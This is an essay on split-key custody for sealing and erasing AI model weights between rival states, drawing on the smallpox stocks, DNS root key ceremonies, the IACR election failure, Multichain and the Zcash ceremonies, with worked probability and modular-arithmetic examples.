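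At a January 2024 meeting of WHO's executive board, the United States and Russia, the two countries that hold the smallpox virus, gave reasons to delay destroying it. The American representative wanted to destroy the stocks only once the world was prepared for an outbreak and no longer needed them for research. Russia's representative supported more work with live virus. Thailand's representative wanted the stocks destroyed, and asked that countries in favour of keeping them pay to make vaccines and drugs affordable for poorer countries (WHO, *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting*, 2024).

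The first deadline passed almost 33 years ago. If states seal a model and agree to decide later whether to erase it, they should probably expect similar delays. The model's owners would argue for keeping it, citing reasons such as safety research or a possible emergency. An agreement could make erasure the default after a fixed number of years, so that a state wanting to keep the model would have to persuade the others.

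Custody at the two sites seems to have gone well. WHO inspects each about every two years, and its *Biosafety inspection reports* list the latest visits as Koltsovo in November 2025 and Atlanta in spring 2026. The Atlanta inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO (2026).

The most serious surprise came in June 2014, when staff at another American facility found 16 decades-old vials that were labeled variola or suspected of containing it. WHO reports that six held live virus, including a previously unrecorded strain. After testing, officials destroyed the vials in front of WHO staff and other witnesses. In 2013, people could sincerely have said that all the world's smallpox was in two freezers, but they would have been wrong.

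A developer could make the same mistake with an old backup, which would be far easier to overlook than a vial. The comparison also understates the risk of deliberate copying. The vials were discovered because nobody was hiding them, and the people who found them reported it. A state that deliberately keeps a copy of a model will not report it, and it needs no special laboratory that might attract attention, because the file is not dangerous to store.

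### Rebuilding what the parties destroyed

In 2016 scientists at the University of Alberta told WHO's advisory committee that they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The virus had been considered extinct for decades. According to Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, the team worked from the recorded genetic sequence of a strain taken from a sick horse in Mongolia in 1976, with modest funding from an American biotech firm. Koblentz thought the medical case for the project was weak.

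The experiment weakened the argument for destroying the vials, because scientists have also published variola's sequence. In 2015, an expert group had told WHO that synthetic biology had increased the risk of smallpox returning. WHO's rules now forbid attempts to make live variola from DNA and bar laboratories outside the two repositories from holding more than 20% of the virus's genetic material. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes how the US government and the companies that make DNA to order began considering stricter screening of orders.

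After the parties erase a sealed model, its developer can likewise train a replacement. Monitoring large chip clusters would guard against this, as screening does for DNA. Monitoring chips is easier in one way because, as Barnett notes, a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Governments can therefore track new chips from the start, although many older ones are already in circulation.

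A virus's sequence is the complete set of instructions for that exact virus, so it resembles a plaintext copy of the weights more than a training recipe. A developer that has lost the weights but kept its code and data cannot in practice recover the same weights. It would have to train a new model with similar abilities, using a similar amount of compute. That model would matter just as much for arms control, but inspectors would have a chance to detect the compute used to train it.

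That protection weakens as training becomes more efficient. The estimate that a permitted run could match a sealed 10^26 FLOP model in about four years is based on a threefold yearly gain, the low end of the range that Barnett cites. At the high end, sixtyfold, it would take about 13 months. Matching the model with 10^22 FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft allows without approval, would take about eight years at the slower rate and just over two at the faster one. Few people would trust either trend to hold over a 10,000-fold gain. But if the draft's ban on efficiency research fails, erasing the model will have delayed an equivalent one by only a few years.

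Distillation is a cheaper method, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one's answers. The old model can't answer anything once the key is gone, so the developer would have to save its answers in advance. A billion words of answers would take up about 6 gigabytes and look like any other text. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled this way typically do much worse than the original. A developer that expects to lose a valuable model still has an incentive to collect as many answers as it can before the ceremony, and a rule that covers only the weights would allow this.

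## The DNS root key, held under split control since 2010

The internet's naming system is a well-documented case of split key custody. Since 2010 ICANN, the American nonprofit that coordinates internet names and addresses, has kept a secret key in guarded rooms, under rules meant to stop its own staff from using the key without outsiders. It has since dealt with a safe that would not open, a pandemic, discontinued hardware and two changes of key, the second in October 2026.

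### What the key signs

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.jp into the numeric address of a computer. A lookup starts at the root zone, a file that lists the top-level domains, such as .com and .jp, and the servers to ask about each one. DNS originally had no way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one, so an attacker could send a bank's customers to a fake copy of its website. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can make.

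Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, check these signatures in a chain:

1. Each resolver stores the public half of the root key signing key (KSK).
2. ICANN uses the private half to sign a list of the root zone's keys, including a working key that belongs to the American company Verisign.
3. Verisign uses its working key to sign the root zone, which includes a hash of the key for .jp.
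4. The operator of .jp signs a hash of the key for example.jp.

No higher key signs the root's key-signing key (KSK). *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone*, published by the internet standards body IETF, calls such a key a trust anchor because trust in it is "assumed and not derived". A thief with the private half could sign a false list of root keys and, if they also controlled a victim's connection, forge an answer for any domain name. If ICANN lost the private half, the existing signatures would eventually expire, and resolvers that check them would fail until they had a new trust anchor.

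### Seven people and a public PIN

ICANN runs the root zone through a unit called IANA, which has two sites for the key, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA generates the key inside a hardware security module, and the key leaves the module only in encrypted form, for backup. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), using it takes at least seven people:

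- A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together.
- Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, open the safes that hold the modules and the smart cards.
- Three of seven outside volunteers, called crypto officers, unlock deposit boxes inside a safe, take out their smart cards and insert them into the module one at a time.

Each site has its own seven officers. They take home only the metal keys to their boxes, and the cards stay on site in tamper-evident bags. The PIN adds no protection, because IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for every card.

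The officers' cards activate a module that already holds the whole signing key, so the officers do not hold pieces of that key. The true k-of-n split protects the backup. Each site has encrypted copies of the signing key, and IANA has split the decryption key among seven other volunteers, any five of whom can together recover it. These recovery key share holders keep their cards in separate places around the world and must prove once a year that they still have them.

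IANA chose these numbers to keep the chance of finding a group willing to collude below one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. With one administrator and one witness on duty, the chance is about nine in 100 million. This calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others'. If the four people on ICANN's side all followed the same orders, a plot would need only three dishonest officers out of seven, and the chance of that is about 1 in 270.

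### What happens at a ceremony

IANA usually holds four key ceremonies a year, alternating between the sites. Before each ceremony, Verisign sends a signing request with its working keys for the next quarter. The request divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). At the ceremony, the participants check the request's hash and the officers activate the module, which signs the keys for each slot. No signature is valid for more than 21 days.

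Outsiders can check much of this afterwards. For the August 2026 ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists the script, a copy annotated during the event, footage from three cameras and the signing log. It also has the signing computer's operating system, with a hash so anyone can confirm they have the same file.

Staff carry backups of a new key to both sites in sealed bags, and the key may not enter service until every backup is in its safe. If IANA loses track of any backup on the way, it must treat the key as compromised and never use it.

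Parties sealing a model could follow the same order by generating a key pair, sending the private key's shares to their permanent locations, and confirming that all had arrived before encrypting anything under the public key. If a courier disappeared with some shares, the parties would lose only an unused key.

### The safe and the pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, one of the safes would not open during routine maintenance. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, wrote that IANA might move the event to Culpeper, which has a complete replica of the facility. IANA instead repaired the safe by having a locksmith drill through it, the method the manufacturer recommends. The job took two days instead of the expected few hours. The ceremony went ahead on the evening of 15 February, according to an attendee's account in APNIC's *Drilling for the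 KSK* (2020).

The delay did no harm, because Verisign already had signatures for the current quarter. But the repair showed that whoever controls the building can drill into the safe within two days. Cameras, seals and witnesses can expose a break-in, but they cannot physically prevent one. Rival states therefore have a reason to keep their own key shares on their own territory.

The next ceremony, due in Culpeper that April, fell during the first COVID-19 lockdowns. Without it, signature checks would have started to fail in July, Domain Incite (2020) reported. IANA moved the ceremony to El Segundo and held it with minimal staff. Four outside volunteers sent in their deposit-box keys, and staff acted for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). ICANN's board approved the plan, under which the ceremony produced nine months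 of signatures instead of three (The Register, 2020). In February 2021 IANA again signed nine months' worth of keys at once.

For that April ceremony, ICANN's staff held four officers' keys, and three were enough. The signing was routine and the volunteers had agreed to this, but the outside check now depended on consent given in advance. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has since formalized the arrangement and allows officers who cannot travel to send their keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. Once enough officers can attend again, IANA holds an extra ceremony and issues new box keys.

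Sealed weights would not need such an exception, because they can stay sealed through a pandemic without causing disruption, whereas ICANN has to use its key every few months or much of the internet has trouble. An agreement could therefore forbid anyone from acting for an absent holder. However, faults go unnoticed when equipment is rarely used. IANA found its broken safe during maintenance the day before it needed the contents, while the holders of a sealed model might discover a dead smart card only after fifteen years.

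Regular rehearsals would help. If the parties had split a private key instead of the data key itself, the holders could practise by jointly decrypting a test number. IANA's yearly inventory of recovery shares is an easier check, but it cannot detect whether a holder has made a copy.

### When the maker stops making the module

Custody hardware wears out long before a long-term agreement ends. By early 2024 IANA had reached hardware security module number eight at each site. In April 2023 it announced that the maker of its Keyper modules was ending production, and that the signing key could not be exported to another company's device. The forum thread *DNS Security and Key Ceremonies* reposts the notice.

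Two weeks after the notice, IANA generated a new signing key, KSK-2023, as planned. It later abandoned the key because the modules were reaching the end of their life, according to slides by ICANN's Roy Arends for NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group. In April 2024, after a delay of about a year, IANA generated another key, KSK-2024, on modules from a different company, Thales.

IANA could solve the problem by making a new key, because resolvers can be updated to trust it. But if the key to a model's weights were stuck in an obsolete module, the parties would have to decrypt the weights and encrypt them again under a new key, which would put a plaintext copy on a machine for the first time in years. Otherwise, they would lose the model when the last module failed.

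Shares that holders can move, such as numbers on a card, avoid this but are also easy to copy. As a compromise, modules could export shares only in encrypted form, to a new device that both sides have examined. The parties would have to plan for this before choosing their first modules, and they would have to repeat the transfer several times to keep a model sealed for thirty years.

### Two changes of key

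IANA aims to use each key for about five years, but the first two have each signed the root zone for roughly eight. Changing the key takes a long time because resolvers around the world must first get the new one. According to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), resolvers that update automatically must see the new key in the root zone, signed by the old key, for at least 30 days before trusting it.

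ICANN postponed the first change of key from 2017 and made it on 11 October 2018, with little disruption. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that the 2010 key was removed gradually. IANA wiped its first modules in 2016 and tested a destruction method on one of them in February 2018. It deleted the 2010 key at one site in May 2019 and at the other three months later, in August, and destroyed the first modules at the same ceremonies.

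That gap was fairly harmless because resolvers no longer trusted the old key, whereas a leftover data key would still decrypt a model's weights. Deleting a retired signing key is a good rehearsal for cryptographic erasure, but a mistake would have done ICANN very little harm.

The second change came on 11 October 2026, when KSK-2024 began signing the root zone. In July ICANN had reported that more than 95% of the resolvers sending it data had adopted the new key. On 15 October it announced that the change was complete and on schedule, but said it was assessing reports of some affected systems (JPRS, the .jp registry, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). According to Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, one administrator reported that some older Ubuntu servers had stopped resolving signed domains, leaving emails undelivered,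 and an ASUS router owner said the firmware recognised only the old key.

IANA plans to revoke the 2017 key on 11 January 2027 and delete it in April. At the next day's ceremony, it plans to bring in six new modules and generate another key.

ICANN can also replace the key if it is lost or stolen. If IANA found at a ceremony that the signing key was lost, Verisign would still have signatures for at least 33 days. IANA aims to publish a new trust anchor within 48 hours, which would leave resolver operators at least 30 days to install it. A sealed model cannot be protected this way if its data key is lost or stolen.

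A key that can be replaced also doesn't need to be as strong. IANA uses a 2,048-bit RSA key because it expects to use each key for about five years. A key of that length would be too weak for weights sealed for decades.

### What rival states could and could not borrow

Rivals could adopt most of IANA's procedures with few changes, including the published scripts, the cameras, the software that outsiders can check, and the rehearsals for destroying equipment. IANA also replaces its volunteers one or two at a time during ordinary ceremonies. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists some who served from 2010 until 2024 or 2025. The parties would need a similar way to replace people, because a seal meant to last decades would outlast several generations of officials.

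The trust model is less useful for rivals, because ICANN selects the volunteers and runs both sites, which are in the United States. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) lists a Russian crypto officer and a Chinese recovery share holder among the first volunteers, but they served as members of the internet community and held no veto for their governments. ICANN also chooses any organisation that takes over the root key. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025), the new operator generates its own key and the old operator destroys its copy of the old key.

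This arrangement is reasonable for the root key because ICANN wants the internet to work, and outsiders mainly need to know that ICANN follows its own rules. But a government sealing a rival's model would have to assume that the site's owner might one day want to break the seal.

Each of the two sites is also equipped to sign without the other, so a fire at one does not stop the work. If the United States and China each had such a site, either could unseal the model alone, which the nested split prevents.

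The root key has been inside a hardware security module since IANA generated it, and routine signing never takes it out. Over-threshold weights, by contrast, have already spent months in readable form on the developer's machines. ICANN would discard a signing key with that history and generate another, as its rules require if even one backup is lost in transit between sites. A developer could replace its weights only by training a new model.

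## Two split keys that failed, in the 2025 IACR election and the Multichain bridge

ICANN can still use the root key after losing several volunteers, because three of the seven officers at a site can activate it. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) needed every key to count the votes in its 2025 election, so it could not count them after one person lost theirs. In 2023, Multichain, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, had a key that was supposedly spread over many servers, but its chief executive controlled all of them.

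### An election that nobody could count

The IACR held the election to fill three director and four officer posts, using Helios, an open-source online voting system (IACR, 2025). Members voted from 17 October to 16 November. Three people on the election committee acted as trustees, and Helios needed all three to decrypt the result, so that no two could read the votes without the third (Turner, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*).

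Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira explain in *REACTIVE* how Helios makes such a key. Each trustee picks a private key and publishes a matching public key, and the system multiplies the public keys together to get the election's public key. For example, working modulo 103 as in Feldman's check, suppose the trustees pick 2, 4 and 1. Each publishes 8 raised to the power of their private key, which gives 64, 79 and 8. The product is 72, which equals 8^7, and 7 is the sum of the three private keys, although nobody ever adds them up.

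A voter's computer encrypts a number as in the threshold-decryption example, by multiplying it by 34 and attaching 64. To reveal the number, each trustee raises 64 to the power of its own private key. The results are 79, 61 and 64, and their product is 34 again. If the trustee whose key is 4 loses it, the other two can compute only 79 × 64 = 9. They lack the factor 61, and with real keys they could not find the missing factor by searching.

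In November 2025 the IACR could not decrypt its election results. Two trustees had uploaded their parts of the decryption, but the third, the Google researcher Moti Yung, had lost his key in what the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". On 21 November the IACR voided the election and began a new one, with the same candidates and electoral roll, that ran until 20 December. Yung resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the outgoing president, replaced him. For the rerun, the association changed the threshold so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result, and it promised clearer written procedures for trustees. The IACR now lists Allison Bishop as president for 2026 to 2028, so the second count presumably worked.

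The IACR had accidentally carried out a cryptographic erasure. The encrypted votes and two of the three keys survived, but the result could not be recovered without the third. The members had to take Yung's word that his key was gone. The public election page showed that his part was missing, as heise online's *WTF* notes, but it would have looked the same if a trustee had kept the key and refused to use it. Nobody had any reason to doubt Yung, but rival governments in the same position would doubt each other.

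The erasure may also wear off, because a large quantum computer could recover the lost key from the public key that Yung had published.

This was an odd mistake for cryptographers to make, since Shamir had published a method for tolerating lost shares 46 years earlier. One reason is that Helios lacked the option. As of 2021, it did not support threshold encryption, according to Carleton College's *Helios Cryptography*. Benaloh and colleagues describe a simple workaround for three trustees sitting around a table. Each gives a copy of their private key to the person on their left, so every trustee has two of the three keys and any two trustees have all of them.

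Requiring every trustee makes a split key fragile, but it also keeps the key-generation code to about a dozen lines of Python, which a knowledgeable trustee can read during the ceremony. Threshold versions need several rounds of secret messages between trustees, and Benaloh and colleagues think even an expert might be uncomfortable reviewing that code on the spot. According to Newser's *Cryptographers' Secret Vote Has One Bizarre Problem*, Ben Adida, who created Helios, told the New York Times that managing secret keys is the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers".

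Benaloh and colleagues had more or less described the accident before it happened. They wrote that when a volunteer loses a key, people will mostly blame the organiser and the technology supplier, which gives both a strong incentive to arrange to hold copies of every key as a precaution. Franklin County, Idaho, tried a threshold system in the 2022 general election. The administrator kept the trustees' devices in its own safe, along with thumb drives holding exported copies of the keys, even though the scheme could already tolerate lost shares.

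A government afraid of losing a sealed model would also be tempted to keep spare copies of its key shares. The copies would make an accidental loss less likely, but they would let the government go back on a promise to destroy its shares.

### The price of a margin

If each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing its share over the life of the seal, all three shares in a 3-of-3 scheme survive with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so the parties have a 14.3% chance of losing the key. In a 2-of-3 scheme they lose it only if at least two holders lose their shares, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. In a 3-of-5 scheme at least three holders have to lose their shares, and the probability drops to 0.12%.

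The same method gives the chance of an unauthorised opening. Suppose each holder also has a 5% chance of being willing to give its share to a thief, the dishonesty rate IANA assumed when planning its ceremonies. A thief who needs all three shares succeeds with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The chance is 0.7% if the thief needs two of three shares, and 0.12% if the thief needs three of five. In the last two schemes, the chances of loss and theft are equal because it takes as many holders to open the seal as to block it.

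By switching from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3, the IACR made an accidental loss about 20 times less likely and a successful plot 58 times more likely. One reader of Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) asked whether the change defeated the purpose of the original rule, since two trustees could now collude. It partly does, but a learned society is probably more likely to have one forgetful trustee than two corrupt ones. Another reader suggested 3-of-5, which would make both a loss and a successful plot less likely than under 2-of-3, if the association can find two more trustees.

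In the nested scheme for rivals, the parties lose the key if either country loses its 3-of-5 half, so the chance of loss is 1 − (1 − 0.00116)², or about 0.23%. An outsider would have to corrupt three officials in each country to get the key. If each official has a 5% chance of being corrupted, the outsider's chance of success is about 1 in 750,000.

That last figure makes the scheme look safer than it is, because the main worry is cheating by a participating government rather than theft by an outsider. If the American government decides to cheat, it can order its own officials to hand over their shares, and only the Chinese holders could stop it. The right-hand column below therefore assumes that everybody on the cheating side cooperates and that each remaining holder has a 5% chance of being corruptible.

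| Scheme | Chance of accidental loss | Chance that a cheating rival can open it |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2, one share per rival | 9.8% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 with a neutral country | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| 6-of-10, five holders per rival | 0.006% | 22.6% |
| 8-of-10, five holders per rival | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Nested, 3-of-5 within each rival | 0.23% | 0.12% |

The 6-of-10 scheme is the least likely to lose the key but the easiest to cheat. The nested scheme is as hard to cheat as the 8-of-10 scheme and about a fifth as likely to fail by accident.

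These results depend heavily on the period the 5% covers. If each holder had a 5% chance of losing its share every year, and nobody replaced lost shares, a nested seal would have about a 94% chance of being lost within 20 years. If each country counted its shares every year and replaced the missing ones, that chance would be about 4.5%. Benaloh and colleagues list protocols that let the remaining holders create a share for a new member, and others that change all the remaining shares so that a missing one becomes useless. Nobody has measured how often officials lose such things, so an agreement should rely more on the yearly count than on any estimate of the loss rate.

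The calculation assumes that shares are lost independently and by accident, so it doesn't cover deliberate destruction. A government that wants the model gone can order all five of its officials to burn their cards at once, and the probability of that depends on politics. If the parties thought there was a 10% chance of such an order over the life of the seal, the chance of losing the model would be a little over 10%. Adding officials or lowering the threshold within that country wouldn't protect against the order. The parties may not consider this a failure, since one reason to split a key between rivals is to let either side erase the model without the other's consent.

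A rival can still use the arithmetic to judge an excuse. Suppose China reported that three of its five officials had lost their shares by accident. The chance of such an accident is about 0.12%. If the Americans had thought there was a 5% chance that China would destroy its shares and call it an accident, they should now consider this about 43 times more likely than a real accident. An honest country with a well-designed half would therefore struggle to convince anyone that an accident was real, which is a good reason to report each lost share at once instead of waiting for the third.

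### One account behind every node

A cryptocurrency bridge such as Multichain holds tokens that users deposit on one blockchain and gives them matching tokens on another. Anyone who can sign for the deposit account can take everything in it. Multichain protected its signing keys with multi-party computation (MPC), in which several servers, called nodes, sign together without any of them holding the whole key. Threshold decryption uses the same idea. In theory, a thief would have had to break into several nodes to get a key.

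Multichain collapsed over about eight weeks in 2023:

- On 21 May Chinese police took the chief executive, known only as Zhaojun, from his home. They also took his computers, phones, hardware wallets and mnemonic phrases (lists of words that can restore a wallet's keys), according to The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO’s sister is detained in China*.
- The team contacted the people who operated the nodes and learned that their access keys no longer worked. All the servers were running under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which no one else on the team could enter, according to the company's statement as quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023).
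- On 30 May Multichain announced that it could not reach him.
- On 4 June his family logged in to the cloud account with information from his home computer. They gave the engineers limited access to repair two parts of the service, The Chain Bulletin's *Multichain ceases operations after CEO’s sister was detained in China* reports.
- On 7 July a large amount of money left the bridge.
- On 14 July Multichain disclosed all this and shut down. By then the police had detained Zhaojun's sister as well.

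Blockworks' *Multichain* put the unauthorised withdrawals at more than $130 million, while Crowdfund Insider reported in its headline that Zhaojun's sister might hold $220 million. It is unclear how far the two sums overlap or who moved the money. Blockworks reported that Multichain held Zhaojun and his sister responsible, but he had been in custody for almost seven weeks by 7 July. Anyone else who could get into the account, or who had Zhaojun's seized devices, might have been able to move the money.

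Multichain's legitimate operators could not use the key, and somebody else apparently could. A threshold is meant to prevent both failures. If one person controls every node, and has a 5% chance of disappearing and a 5% chance of being dishonest, the key has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen, however many nodes there are.

The node operators seem to have been real people with their own credentials, so the arrangement probably looked sound from outside. A test would not have revealed the problem either, because nodes that all sit in one cloud account produce exactly the same signatures as nodes in ten countries. An auditor would have had to ask who paid for the servers, or suspend one person's access and see how many nodes stopped.

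### What makes two holders independent

The holders of a split key have to be independent in practice. Each needs to generate its own part on hardware it trusts, with its own staff and preferably its own software, and needs some way to check what the others are doing. Benaloh and colleagues examined how four elections had handled this and found that all of them fell short to some degree.

The trouble can start when the holders generate the key. In the example with 2, 4 and 1, suppose the third trustee waits until the other two have published 64 and 79, whose product is 9. It wants the election's public key to be 14, because it knows that 14 is 8^5. Since 9 × 13 leaves 14, it publishes 13 instead of an honest key. The others see three public keys and a correct product, but the third trustee can decrypt everything alone with the private key 5.

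Helios prevents this by making each trustee prove that it knows the private key behind the number it publishes. A well-known threshold protocol instead has the trustees check one another's shares, which works only if enough of them are honest. Benaloh and colleagues show that in a 3-of-3 election, two dishonest trustees could pass every check and still give one of them control of the key. An earlier published security proof did not account for this attack.

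Two rivals cannot assume an honest majority, so they would have to use the version with proofs or commit to their numbers before revealing them. The simplest protection may be the layered seal, in which each country's machine adds its own encryption and neither side's choice of key can cancel the other's.

Corrupted software or hardware can show a trustee everything the trustee expects to see while sending the secret elsewhere. To limit this risk, trustees in a Helios election at the University of Louvain in Belgium used laptops without hard drives or network cards, started them from CDs, and destroyed the CDs afterwards. Swiss Post keeps its four election keys on machines running four different operating systems, so that a flaw in one would not expose the rest. But the teams who run those machines all seem to work for Swiss Post. The Swiss cantons also generate keys of their own, which may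 be the more useful separation.

People are harder to separate than machines. The Idaho trustees were ordinary citizens using devices the administrator gave them. Benaloh and colleagues write that trustees are often "reduced to automata", pressing buttons when told to. If the administrator had asked for an extra decryption, probably nobody would have noticed. Benaloh and colleagues would like trustees to bring their own devices and software and to inspect what they are decrypting, but concede that this is still far from current practice.

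Rival governments would bring much of what these elections lacked. China would not accept a laptop from the American delegation, and neither government would put its shares in the other's cloud account. Both have cryptographers who can write their own software and read the other side's. Each also has a motive to question every request, unlike a volunteer at a county election. A direct repeat of Multichain between the two halves of a nested key is hard to imagine.

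Rivalry does very little within each half. The five American officials would work for one government and might all receive the same device from the same supplier. If there were a 1% chance that a fault in that device ruined all five shares, and the same chance in China, the chance of losing the model would rise from 0.23% to about 2.2%, nearly all of it from the common fault. A country can avoid most of this added risk by letting no more than two of its five officials use the same model of device or keep their shares in the same building. One fault or one fire would then leave at least three shares, which is enough.

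Its rival will want to know whether it has stored its shares in separate places, because if one side loses its shares, both lose the model. But a government is unlikely to tell its main adversary where its officials keep their shares, since a thief could use that information. The two sides could hold a yearly test decryption, which would show that at least three Chinese shares still work but not whether all five are stored together. They might have to settle for a written description of the arrangements, or let a neutral inspector visit the storage sites without revealing their locations.

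Something like the Multichain failure could happen again through a neutral holder. A small country that agrees to keep a share may have no industry that makes secure hardware. It might buy a device from an American company, have the company's staff set it up, and store the backup with an American cloud provider. In the 2-of-3 scheme, the United States could then perhaps decrypt the weights using its own share and the one it secretly controlled. The Chinese delegation would have as much reason to examine the neutral country's device, suppliers, and maintenance contracts as to examine the American device.

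## The Zcash ceremonies and the problem of proving a key was destroyed

Before the cryptocurrency Zcash launched in October 2016, its developers needed a secret key that nobody could use again after its first use. They split the key among six people, so that it would be gone for good if any one of them destroyed their piece. Rival states could use the same method to erase a sealed model, but the Zcash developers ran into several of the ways it can go wrong.

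### Why Zcash needed a secret

Bitcoin publishes every transaction, so anyone can check that nobody is spending coins that don't exist. Zcash lets users hide the sender, recipient and amount. Users who do this attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the coins are real and theirs to spend but reveals nothing else. The proofs that Zcash first used need a set of public numbers called parameters. Zooko Wilcox, chief executive of Electric Coin Company, explained in the company's *The Design of the Ceremony* that making these parameters is much like generating a public key and a private key and then destroying the private one.

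Anyone who kept the private key could forge proofs and create coins from nothing. They couldn't steal other people's coins or see their transactions, but because the amounts were hidden, the extra money might go unnoticed. Wilcox called the private key "the toxic waste". One trusted party could have made the parameters and deleted the key, but the ability to counterfeit might be reason enough for that party to cheat, according to NCC Group's *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation*.

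The developers therefore used a protocol in which the private key never existed in one place. The arithmetic modulo 103 from Feldman's check is enough for a simplified version, in which three people want to publish 8^s without any of them knowing s:

1. The first picks 3 and publishes 8^3 = 100.
2. The second picks 5 and publishes 100^5 = 66.
3. The third picks 2 and publishes 66^2 = 30.

The result, 30, is 8^13, because the three picks multiply to 3 × 5 × 2 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. Working out the 13 requires all three picks. If the second person destroys the 5, the other two know only that s is 6 times an unknown number, so s could still be any value from 1 to 16. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer could not work back to the 5 from the published results.

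### Six stations and one DVD

Wilcox ran one of the six stations. The other operators were people he trusted, and he hid three of them behind pseudonyms until later. "Moses Spears" was Derek Hinch of NCC Group, a security firm that the company had secretly hired. "Fabrice Renault" was Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who was sceptical of the exercise. "John Dobbertin" was Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, according to *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man* (Locke, 2022).

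Each operator bought a new computer, removed its wireless hardware before switching it on, and never connected it to a network. The secret piece stayed on that machine. The operator copied the results of each calculation to a write-once DVD and carried it to a second computer, which sent them to the other stations. The process took two days. The DVDs left a record that a hacker could not erase, and the company published a chain of hashes of all the messages.

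The journalist Morgen Peck watched the ceremony at Wilcox's station, in a Colorado hotel room, and described it in IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*. She could confirm that the computer was new, that its hard drive had been removed, and that the operators smashed its memory chips and burned them in a fire pit. She couldn't check the software, because she lacked the training and the company had not yet released the code. During the ceremony, her phone began playing audio from the operators' video call, which she had not joined. A first examination of the phone found no explanation.

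Todd drove across British Columbia with his computer in a foil-lined box and afterwards burned it with a propane torch. He later decided that this had mattered less than he thought. In his talk *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, he pointed out that all six operators had started their computers from copies of the same DVD. It held hundreds of megabytes of precompiled software that nobody could realistically audit, plus a compiler released the day before. The build instructions asked for the latest stable compiler instead of naming a version, so anyone who tried to reproduce the DVD later would get a different result. Todd admitted that he didn't know what his own machine had done. He has also taken down his written account of the ceremony because of questions about the software builds.

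If each of the six stations had an independent 20% chance of leaking its piece, the chance that all six leaked would be 0.2^6, or about 1 in 15,600. If there was also a 1% chance that somebody had tampered with the shared DVD, the total risk would be about 1%, and burning the computers would not have reduced it.

Wilcox conceded that outsiders could not be certain either. The six could have faked the event and its video as "a stage-magic trick" while secretly copying their pieces. He had picked people he trusted not to do that, but he accepted that this was little help to anyone who didn't know them.

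The company needed new parameters for an upgrade in 2018, and this time it let far more people take part. Under the new protocol, a participant could add a contribution at any time, destroy the secret behind it and leave. The first phase took 87 contributions between November 2017 and April 2018, and the second took more than 90 by early August, according to Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC*. Each phase needed only one honest contributor to be secure. Two participants generated random numbers from radioactive material aboard a plane. The programmer Filippo Valsorda wrote his own version of the software, which was probably more useful because a flaw in the standard code would then not necessarily affect everyone.

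Adding people helps a lot if they are independent. If each person had a 90% chance of being compromised, the chance that all of them were compromised would be 53% with six people and about 1 in 10,000 with 87.

### Counterfeiting without the secret

On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, found a flaw in the 2014 paper behind the original proofs. The paper's method for generating parameters produced some numbers that users did not need, and a cheat could use them to turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. The developers had left these numbers out of the parameter file, but the ceremony's transcript, which the company had put online, included them. Anyone with the transcript could counterfeit Zcash even if all six operators had destroyed their secrets (Electric Coin Company, 2019).

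Four people knew about the flaw at first. They took the transcript offline and told everyone else that it had disappeared by accident. One of them, Sean Bowe, had a backup, and he and Wilcox split control of it. Bowe held the encryption key, and Wilcox put the USB drive in a safe-deposit box. They later destroyed the backup. The upgrade of 28 October 2018 removed the flaw, and the company disclosed it in February 2019, saying it had found no sign of counterfeiting.

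In November 2018 Bowe rebuilt the transcript from the participants' DVDs. The company had removed the file from its website and destroyed the backup, but the DVDs, which the operators had kept so that the ceremony could be checked, contained another copy. States sealing a model will also want recordings and logs. They should design the ceremony so that these can't help anyone recover the weights or the key, because somebody will probably keep the records longer than planned.

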